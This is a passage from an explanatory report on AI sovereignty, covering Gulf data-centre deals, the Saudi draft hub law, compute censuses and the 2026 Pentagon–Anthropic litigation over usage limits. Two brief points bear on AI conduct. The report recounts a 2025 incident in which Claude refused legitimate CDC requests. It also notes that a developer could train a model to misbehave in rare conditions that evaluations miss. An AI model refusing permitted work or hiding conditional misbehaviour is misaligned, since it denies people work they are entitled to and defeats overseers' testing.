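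Stargate UAE was also the first project of OpenAI for Countries, a programme for building data centres with foreign governments. OpenAI wanted ten such facilities and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, around the Asia-Pacific region to find partners. Its competitors sell similar packages. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, found that these products give countries more control over infrastructure, data and local deployment, but often rearrange a country's dependence instead of removing it. A government that moves from an American cloud to a national data centre running OpenAI's models still depends on an American supplier, though perhaps on better terms.

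### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia proposed to let foreign law into its buildings. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. Despite the title, the draft deals mostly with hosting data. A "hub" is a data centre or a defined part of one, and there would be three kinds:

- A **private hub** would hold only the data of a foreign state, the "guest country", that had signed a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains that it would operate strictly under the guest country's law, and that the guest country would answer for compliance with international law.
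- An **extended hub** would let private data centre companies offer services on the same basis, if they made a further arrangement.
- A **virtual hub** would need no foreign premises. A provider in Saudi Arabia would host its customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved.

The third kind would have been the most useful to an AI company. A developer could use cheap Saudi electricity and promise a German bank that German law applied to its data and that German courts could give orders about it. In *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), the law firm CMS foresaw tension between the law of a company's home state and Saudi national interests. Saudi police would still control the street outside the data centre, and a later Saudi government could repeal the Saudi law allowing this arrangement.

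The draft has not become law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. In March 2026 Semafor reported that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both still exploring frameworks for digital embassies.

| | Building | Machines | Weights or data | Law on site | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Estonia's data embassy** | Luxembourg, which rents out the room | Estonia | Estonia | International and EU law, then Luxembourg's | Either state, after 24 months |
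| **Microsoft and G42** | Microsoft or G42, depending on the site | The same | Microsoft, for models it hosts | The UAE's, plus American trade rules by contract | Either company; the United States by refusing chips |
| **Stargate UAE** | G42, through Khazna | OpenAI and Oracle, as announced | OpenAI and Oracle, if they install models | The UAE's, plus American export law on the chips | The companies; either government in practice |
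| **OpenAI for Countries** | Usually a local partner | Varies | OpenAI, unless it hands over a copy | The host state's, plus American law on OpenAI | OpenAI or the partner, by contract |
| **Saudi private hub (draft)** | On Saudi soil; owner may vary | The guest country or its contractor | The guest country | The guest country's | Either state, on the terms of their agreement |

The party that owns the data also runs the machines only in the two arrangements between states. In the three that involve frontier companies, the host state gets the building, pays for its electricity and has the power to enter it, while an American company keeps the model.

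### Counting computing power in three ways

Compute sovereignty is a government's control over enough of the specialised computing power, or "compute", needed to train and run AI models. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) proposes measuring it at three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies make the chips.

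One survey covered nine public cloud providers that hold about 70 per cent of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. It used the providers' customer websites to record which AI chips a customer could rent in each "cloud region", a cluster of large, connected data centres. The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but as OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains, it records which types of chip are available at a location and not how many, so a region with a few racks counts the same as one with fifty thousand chips.

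The researchers found 225 regions, of which 132, located in 33 countries, had AI chips. The United States had 26 of these, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suited to training models, and the other nine could only run them, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

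Most of the 33 countries depend on foreign providers. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies ran 87 of the regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 26 of the regions are in the United States, so American companies run at least 61 abroad. The European Union has 27 regions, so non-European companies run at least 21 of them.

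In the third count, only the United States and China have domestic suppliers of AI chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which adds that American companies supply more than 95 per cent of the world's AI chips. The census covers locations and chip types but does not count chips, so it cannot establish that share.

The researchers give the highest level of sovereignty only to countries whose own companies run data centres on their own soil, which are the United States, China and a handful of European countries. They concede that the census leaves out smaller local providers, which may matter a good deal in their home markets. It also leaves out private clusters, where frontier developers do much of their training. Like the count of data centre projects by Richardson and colleagues, the census suggests that foreign companies run a large part of the computing power in most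 countries that have any. But it measures only presence and ownership, while a dispute would depend on who could enter the building, shut the machines down or keep them running.

### Embassies, bases and Guantánamo Bay

International law has a long experience of one state's people and property inside another state's borders, and it handles them in several ways.

An embassy stands on the host state's territory. Article 22 of the Vienna Convention bars the host's agents from entering without the head of mission's consent, requires the host to protect the premises, and exempts them from search and seizure. The host's law still applies inside, and diplomats have a duty to respect it. The host cannot prosecute them, but it can expel an ambassador. The host must respect the building and the archives even if the two states go to war.

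A status of forces agreement sets the legal status of one state's troops in another. Under the NATO agreement of 1951, both states have criminal jurisdiction over a visiting soldier. The soldier's own state has priority for offences committed on duty or against its own people and property, and the host state has priority for most others. The visiting force may police its own camps. Any member can leave the agreement on one year's notice.

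US control of Guantánamo Bay is much closer to ownership. In the 1903 lease, the United States recognised Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty" over the land, and Cuba gave it "complete jurisdiction and control". A 1934 treaty keeps the lease in force until both states agree to end it or the United States leaves. Cuba has objected to the base since its revolution but cannot end the lease alone. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo could ask American courts to review their detention. The government had argued that the Constitution did not guarantee them this review because Cuba was sovereign there. The majority looked instead at practical control, which it found the United States had held completely and without interruption for more than a century.

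| | Who may enter by force | Whose law binds people there | Is control exclusive? | Can the owner copy or withdraw it from afar? | How control ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Embassy** | Nobody, without the mission's consent | The host's, but it cannot prosecute diplomats | Over entry, yes | Files yes, building no | Closure, or a break in relations |
| **NATO base** | The visiting force polices its camps; the host by arrangement | Both states' | No | Troops can leave, land cannot | One year's notice, or withdrawal |
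| **Guantánamo Bay** | The United States | American | Yes, in practice | No | Both agree, or the United States leaves |
| **Data embassy** | Nobody, without Estonia's consent, except in an emergency | Luxembourg's | Over the data, yes | Yes | 24 months' notice |
| **Commercial data centre** | The host's police | The host's; the operator also answers to its home state | No | Yes | Contract, an order from either state, or a remote shutdown |

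Estonia's server room in Luxembourg has legal protection close to an embassy's. A commercial data centre such as Stargate UAE has no such protection unless the host state grants it separately. Emirati police need a legal basis under UAE law to enter a building in Abu Dhabi, but they do not need Washington's permission.

The law that applies to the people inside matters less for a data centre than for a military base. The Supreme Court had to decide what legal protections the prisoners at Guantánamo had, but a data centre holds only a few technicians, and its models mostly affect people elsewhere. American law reaches the data centre through the company's headquarters, as it does under the CLOUD Act.

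The larger difference is that a model's weights can be in several places at once. If Cuba took back Guantánamo, the United States would no longer have it, but if the UAE copied a model's weights, the UAE and the developer would each control a copy. A developer can also delete its weights from servers in Abu Dhabi overnight by network command and still have copies at home, which no government can do with a harbour.

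### What a host state would gain by seizing a data centre

Under the enforcement rules Dodge describes, a state may send its police into a data centre on its own soil, although it may owe the owner compensation. The developer of Stargate UAE's buildings already belongs to a group that the UAE's national security adviser controls, so seizure there would mean taking the chips and software from the American companies that run them.

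The machines would be valuable to a new owner. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more, most of it for servers, so the first 200 megawatts at Abu Dhabi would cost about $10 billion. The chips would keep working after the Americans left, and the new owner could run open-weight models on them, including Chinese ones. But chips fail, and replacing them would require an American licence, which the US government would not grant.

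Seizing the weights is less certain to succeed. The host would get them only if the operator had installed them there and left the stored files unencrypted or the keys within reach, and cutting the power would clear the working memory. If officials did obtain a readable copy, they could run it for as long as they had machines, without paying anyone or obeying any usage policy. They would get no new versions, security fixes or help from the engineers who built it. A hospital or tax office might manage with an old model for years, but an army or software industry competing with countries that had the latest one would soon be at a disadvantage.

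A host state that seized a data centre would lose future ones too, because no American company would send more chips. The UAE has particular reason for caution. Its ambassador said in May 2026 that it had invested a trillion dollars in the United States and committed $1.4 trillion over the next decade, and American authorities could freeze some of that property as easily as Emirati police could enter a data centre. Seizure makes more sense for a government that expects to lose access anyway. If the developer has already announced that it is leaving, the host has little more to lose by keeping the hardware.

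### The Gulf data centres in the 2026 war

Iran, a third country, was the first to use force against data centres in the Gulf. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE directly, and another landed nearby and damaged a third site in Bahrain, according to a company statement reported by Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* adds that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud, and that the Uptime Institute, which advises on data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

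The strikes started fires, and the water used to put them out did further damage. Banking apps and company systems in the area stopped working. Amazon told customers to move their work to other AWS regions, and most in Bahrain did so before April, when a second cluster there failed and the whole Bahrain region became unavailable. In September, Amazon conceded that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of its three UAE zones, or recover data that Bahrain customers had not moved in time, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. These were ordinary cloud sites, and there are no reports of lost frontier model weights.

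Only customers without a copy elsewhere lost their data. The UAE, which normally keeps its companies' data in the country, let some of them send it abroad. Estonia had paid for a room in Luxembourg to prepare for this kind of emergency. Jesse Marks, a Gulf analyst whom Semafor quoted the day after the first strikes, wanted contracts that let operators shift critical AI systems to allied countries "within minutes of a disruption".

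The operator's nationality seems to have mattered to Iran. Its Revolutionary Guard threatened Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia by name, and in April its armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the Stargate UAE site. The Emirati company Khazna told the Khaleej Times that all its data centres stayed in operation. Khazna has a commercial interest in saying so, and drones may have been aimed at its sites and missed, but its account is consistent with Iran treating Amazon's buildings as American.

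Emirati officials have since been revising the plan for the campus, according to six people familiar with the matter cited by Reuters. Four of the six said the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was going as planned.

### Is a data centre like territory?

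The best argument for comparing foreign data centres to territory is that every model runs somewhere, and the state that holds that place decides who enters, whether the electricity stays on and whether the site is defended against drones. A campus that takes years and tens of billions of dollars to build cannot move when politics changes. Foreign powers have long gained influence by building ports, canals and bases in other countries, often under agreements that left the host's formal sovereignty intact. *Boumediene* gives the comparison some legal support, because the Court considered who controlled Guantánamo in practice as well as who was formally sovereign under the treaty. If American staff decide what runs in a building in Abu Dhabi and who may use it, and the host has promised not to interfere, the host's sovereignty over that building might come to resemble Cuba's over Guantánamo.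 A Saudi hub under foreign law would go further than any arrangement an American company has so far secured.

One argument against treating foreign data centres as territory is that a company cannot stay in the Gulf against the host's wishes, as the United States has done at Guantánamo. The United States has its own troops and water supply there, and has stayed for over sixty years despite Cuba's objections. A data centre whose operator fell out with the host would lose its electricity the same day. The host also depends on the developer, which can withdraw the model weights and leave it with only the chips. Either side can therefore stop the work, but neither can continue it alone, at least at the frontier, whereas a state that controls territory can carry on without the other side's agreement.

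The second argument seems stronger for frontier systems, and the first for the computing power they run on. A host state's position most resembles that of a country that flies American fighter aircraft. The planes are on its own runways and its own pilots fly them, but the spare parts and software updates come from the United States. Buyers of such aircraft bargain over parts and maintenance. A government negotiating for a data centre would likewise do well to bargain for software keys that do not expire, a store of spare chips and a long notice period, such as the 24 months Estonia obtained.

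## January to September 2026: the Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on military use

Governments that buy American AI worry that the supplier will withdraw it or restrict how they use it. In 2026 the United States government had the same worry about one of its own companies. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was running Anthropic's Claude models on its own systems under a usage policy that barred two military uses. The department wanted both limits removed. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut the company out of all federal work and to stop every defence contractor from dealing with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the court records show how much control a developer keeps over a model it has already delivered. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court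 for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

### The "any lawful use" clause

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 the military policy let customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

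In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made this demand general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

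Under such a clause a supplier cannot object that a lawful use is dangerous or beyond the model's ability. The department's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and few outsiders will learn of a secret use and be able to dispute it. The clause also permits more whenever the rules loosen. The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is an internal directive, which a Secretary can rewrite. American agencies can buy from brokers personal data that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. A contract that forbids a specific use still forbids it after the directive or the law changes.

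Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

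### A question about an operation, and a deadline

American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Venezuela and the other states where American forces operate had no say in this, and neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic needed their consent.

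Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation during a conversation with a company that supplies the department with operational software. Judge Lin's account does not identify the operation, and the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence or the legality or morality of the mission. Michael pointed to nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to it. The remark was thin evidence of a plan to interfere, but it did show the department that people at Anthropic were paying attention to particular missions, which military planners dislike.

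Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency, or he might declare Claude essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access it wanted.

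President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies that relied on it, such as the department, six months to do so. In the same post he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. On its face this covered foreign companies too, so a European manufacturer that sold parts to the US Air Force would have had to stop using Claude even for accounting.

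Agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped Claude within days. On 3 March Hegseth signed designations under two statutes. Negotiations continued, and on the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

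The Pentagon took longer to remove Claude than to ban it. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related work was 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain*. Around April, press reports said that other parts of the government, the National Security Agency and NASA, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. Asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said "Not for sort of war activities", which does not rule out other uses.

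### The terms OpenAI accepted

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department. In a statement on 28 February, which it revised a few days later after criticism, OpenAI accepted that the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, the term Anthropic had rejected. It also listed three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. The contract wording that OpenAI published is more conditional than that list. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The revision added a bar on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

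OpenAI argued that the main protection was how it would deliver the models. It would provide them only through the cloud, never on devices at the front. It would also run and update its own safety filters and keep its security-cleared staff involved. It added that the contract cites the laws and policies on surveillance and weapons as they stood at signing, so relaxing them later would not loosen the contract's terms. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" and wrote that much of what OpenAI and the department had said about it was untrue.

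Only the two parties can check the full contract, but the two companies took nearly opposite positions. Anthropic had strict wording but, as the litigation established, no means of enforcing it, because it had handed over a copy of its system. OpenAI accepted looser wording and kept its system on servers where it could watch for misuse and block it. As in the Toronto hospital example, the difference was between selling a closed copy, as Anthropic did, and hosting access, as OpenAI did. Oddly, the department preferred the arrangement in which the supplier could interfere, though it had said it feared such interference. OpenAI's promise not to object to lawful uses probably mattered more to the department than the technical setup.

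### Who should set the limits

The department's case begins with accountability. Voters choose the President, Congress writes the laws of war into US statute and funds the armed forces, and officers who break those laws face courts martial, while an AI company's executives answer to shareholders. Missile makers do not choose targets, and if each AI supplier could add its own prohibitions, the armed forces would have to follow a mix of private rules that no legislature had passed and that companies could change between campaigns.

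There is also an operational argument against the limits. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of them. A commander with drones approaching cannot ask a company's lawyers for permission. The limits are also unclear in some cases. A system that shoots down incoming missiles has to act faster than a person can approve each shot, and a search for one foreign agent can collect data on thousands of Americans. A supplier that thinks a customer has broken a limit may withhold its next model, and the customer cannot predict when.

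Contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the department, so a limit Anthropic imposes on a contractor can apply to a system whose military buyer never dealt with Anthropic. Michael asked on television, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" He also said there that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a broader ban than the two limits in the court record. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, conceded in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he argued that it may not become essential to a mission and then reserve control over lawful uses.

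Anthropic's first argument is that a company that has trained and tested a model knows better than its customer where the model fails. Manufacturers of engines and medicines routinely forbid uses for which their products are unsafe. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from how the models behave and were not an attempt at "second-guessing" the department's expertise. A general who overrules such a warning may kill civilians or his own soldiers. On surveillance, the company could also argue that a promise to obey the law offers little protection, because the technique barely existed when legislators wrote the law.

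Anthropic also denied that it had a veto. It said it had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit operations case by case, and that the department had worked under the same two limits for two years without complaint. The department could buy from another supplier if it disliked the limits, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. If refusing to sell for one purpose counts as taking command of the army, then no supplier can refuse the government anything. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in court, as did OpenAI and Google employees acting as individuals.

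Whether Anthropic's usage limits amount to a veto depends largely on how easily the department could replace Claude. If several companies sell equally good models, a usage limit is an ordinary term of sale, and a customer who rejects it loses little. If one model is much better than the rest, its maker's refusal changes what the armed forces can do, and there is some truth in calling it a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic both that its model was exquisite and that he had many other vendors. The department's best argument is about products that are hard to remove once installed. That is a good reason to settle the terms before buying, but a much weaker reason to punish a supplier for keeping to terms the department had already accepted.

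### What the government could do about a refusal

The department's simplest option is to stop buying Claude. Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that the department may choose its AI vendors, and her orders never required it to keep Claude. Officials who want to bar a company from federal contracts more generally must follow the ordinary debarment rules, which give the company notice and a chance to respond. Either step would deprive the department of Claude rather than give it a version without limits.

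Requiring a clause in every contract, as Hegseth did in January, puts pressure on the whole industry at once. A company that wants any of the department's business has to accept the clause, and refusing becomes harder when its rivals accept. But the clause binds only the companies that sign it, and it doesn't change the model. Even with a contractual right to every lawful use, the department may find that the model refuses some uses or does them badly.

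A supply chain risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier quickly, including indirectly through its contractors. An analysis on Just Security describes the older of the two statutes as a tailored power to override normal contracting to protect the most sensitive military systems. The statute covers those systems and the technology that contractors supply for them, but gives the Secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or a contractor's use of Claude in unrelated work. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic and stopped defending it. By then, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

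These measures all punish or exclude a company, and only the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, could have compelled Anthropic to supply something. It lets the President require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders, if he finds the company capable of doing so. In 2020 President Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it was already preparing to do. In 2023 President Biden used another part of the Act to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act, but the government never used it against the company, so no court has tested what the government could require of a model's developer under it.

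The government could more easily have defended an order for the existing model without the two limits. The limits were only written terms and the Pentagon already had copies of the model, so Anthropic would not have had to build anything. The Commerce Department's rules on such orders let a company reject a customer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government would have replied that a company cannot escape a compulsory order by writing its objections into its standard contract, and a court might well have agreed.

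An order to retrain Claude is more doubtful. The government could argue that Anthropic already trains special models for national security customers and that a more obedient one would be the same kind of product. But the Act is about accepting and performing orders, and the same Commerce rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic has never sold a model trained to operate lethal weapons without human control. It would also have raised the First Amendment, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI tried to make it write software to unlock a dead terrorist's phone. The FBI found another way in, and the courts never settled whether the government can compel a company to write code it objects to. Based on the text of the Act and the rules, compelled retraining looks more likely to fail than succeed, although judges give the executive a good deal of room in wartime.

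Even if an order had succeeded, engineers who objected to the work would have had to do it. The department later argued that Anthropic might hide defects in new versions of Claude. If it believed that, it had good reason not to want a version that Anthropic's engineers had trained under orders. Judge Lin saw a related contradiction, since Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and then, within days, declared it a threat.

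All these measures applied to purchases by the American government and its suppliers, so a hospital in Toronto could keep using Claude. The June 2026 order did restrict such a hospital's use of the two newer models it covered.

### What Anthropic could do to a delivered model

The department's formal reason for the designation was Anthropic's control over Claude. Michael set it out in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, the only risk analysis behind the decision. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the department would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

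Anthropic replied with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, and the government offered no evidence against them. Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or to a main contractor. The delivered model does not learn or degrade with use. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see what anyone asks it. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores each question for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The two limits on use were therefore purely contractual. If the military had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no technical way to stop it and might never have found out.

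The department was in an even stronger position than the Toronto hospital with its closed copy. Anthropic could not shut the model down, so it must not have had an expiring software key to withhold.

The department's argument changed once these facts were in evidence. On 17 March Michael still warned the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later he discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were concerned that Anthropic might secretly change a new version before handing it over, and wrote that real-time access after deployment "is not DoW's true concern". At a hearing on 30 July, which Lawfare covered live, they spoke of guardrails that the company might not disclose.

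This later argument is more substantial. Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and in training it decides what the model will do well, do badly or refuse. The commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, live filters that can block harmful activity, and the usage policy. Only the training is built into the weights and goes wherever they go. The department cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nobody had intended to obstruct public health work, and Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, but the incident shows that a model can refuse legitimate government requests without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

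Judge Lin gave this little weight. Cloud providers and the department test every new version on tasks like those it will perform before approving it, and the department decides whether to install it. The government gave her no reason to think the tests inadequate, and did not claim that its own audit of Anthropic's software had found any wrongdoing. It also conceded that Anthropic's models were no riskier than any other "black box" model. She may have been too confident in the tests, since testers find only the behaviour their questions bring out, and a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave in rare conditions that nobody thought to try. But every developer, including OpenAI, could do the same, so the only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that the department did not trust it.

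### The two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had used two statutes that must be challenged in different courts. A challenge to the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, goes to an ordinary federal court, and Anthropic chose San Francisco, where the case went to Judge Lin. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear a challenge to the second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes' definitions of "supply chain risk" look alike at first sight.

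| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who creates the risk** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What that person may do** | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| **What the law protects** | National security systems | Information technology and telecoms products and services, and the data on them |
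| **Harm in view** | Someone spies on the system, or denies, disrupts or otherwise degrades its working | Someone spies on the product, or denies, disrupts or otherwise manipulates its working |
| **Ruling on Anthropic** | Unlawful (Judge Lin, 27 August) | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September, 2–1) |

Judge Lin suspended the bans on 26 March and ruled fully against them five months later. She found that Anthropic did not fit the first definition. Congress wrote it in 2010 to deal with hidden sabotage, such as counterfeit parts and malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. She reasoned that if a supplier could be called an adversary for being stubborn or asking awkward questions, the definition would no longer limit the Secretary.

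He had also skipped steps that Congress and the department's own rules require. He declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record shows that anyone considered one. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government can then defeat the claim by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin relied on the officials' own words: Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was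 behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it had acted only once Anthropic refused the contract terms. Lin answered that the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. She added that, by the government's own account in court, it would still have feared a doctored model even if Anthropic had accepted the terms.

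She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the ban, which would have let it correct Michael's mistakes about the technology. The company lost one main claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. In its *Order* (2026), the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement in wartime, and asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

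Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. He held that the court owed the department deference on national security and that the second statute requires no hostile motive. He read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. On that reading, what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court.

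The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to access or change a model after delivery, but concluded that the way it trains Claude could still constrain the department's operations. On this view, a developer that trains a model to respect the developer's limits already controls how the product functions in the customer's hands. The majority adopted the later, better version of the department's argument and treated the risk as sufficient, without proof that Anthropic had built either limit into Claude Gov. Read literally, this reasoning could cover any AI developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some things.

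Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read its verbs together and looked at its history, and concluded that Congress had aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would count as a sure source of manipulation merely for being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the department finds unreasonable. The wording gives some support to both readings. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the acts in its list, which suggests that the others need no malice. But "sabotage" also implies bad intent, and judges often read the last, general item in a list in light of the specific ones before it. It seems unlikely that Congress used a 2018 statute about spies in the supply chain to settle, without saying so, whether contractors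 may limit the use of their products.

The majority distinguished Lin's interpretation of § 3252 rather than rejecting it, as the Mondaq analysis stresses. The D.C. Circuit was applying a different statute, which refers to "any person" where § 3252 refers to "an adversary", so both courts could be right about their own statutes. But they drew conflicting conclusions about motive from the same events. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it was responding to the refusal of a contract term. They also split on procedure. The majority agreed that the department had skipped steps the statute requires before a designation, but called the error harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That is a strange test, because it makes a hearing matter less the more firmly an official has already decided.

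### The request for a rehearing

Lin's injunction blocks the § 3252 designation and the agencies' wider boycott, but the § 4713 designation remains in force, so the department can still order contractors to remove Claude from department work. According to Mondaq, contractors have no duty to do so until a contracting officer tells them in writing, though the National Law Review advised them to treat the designation as an active requirement.

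On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also disputed that the missing notice was harmless, and said the ruling conflicted with the circuit's own due process decisions and ignored plain evidence of retaliation. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. That argument is hard to reconcile with the majority's reading, which could apply to any supplier whose terms limit what a product does.

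The full court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He counted three major cases since 2018 in which the circuit had reversed panel rulings that sided with the executive. Under the court's rules, a decision to rehear would set aside the panel's judgment. But the designation would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it, which the panel had refused to do in April.

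## April to July 2026: the order that closed two models to foreigners

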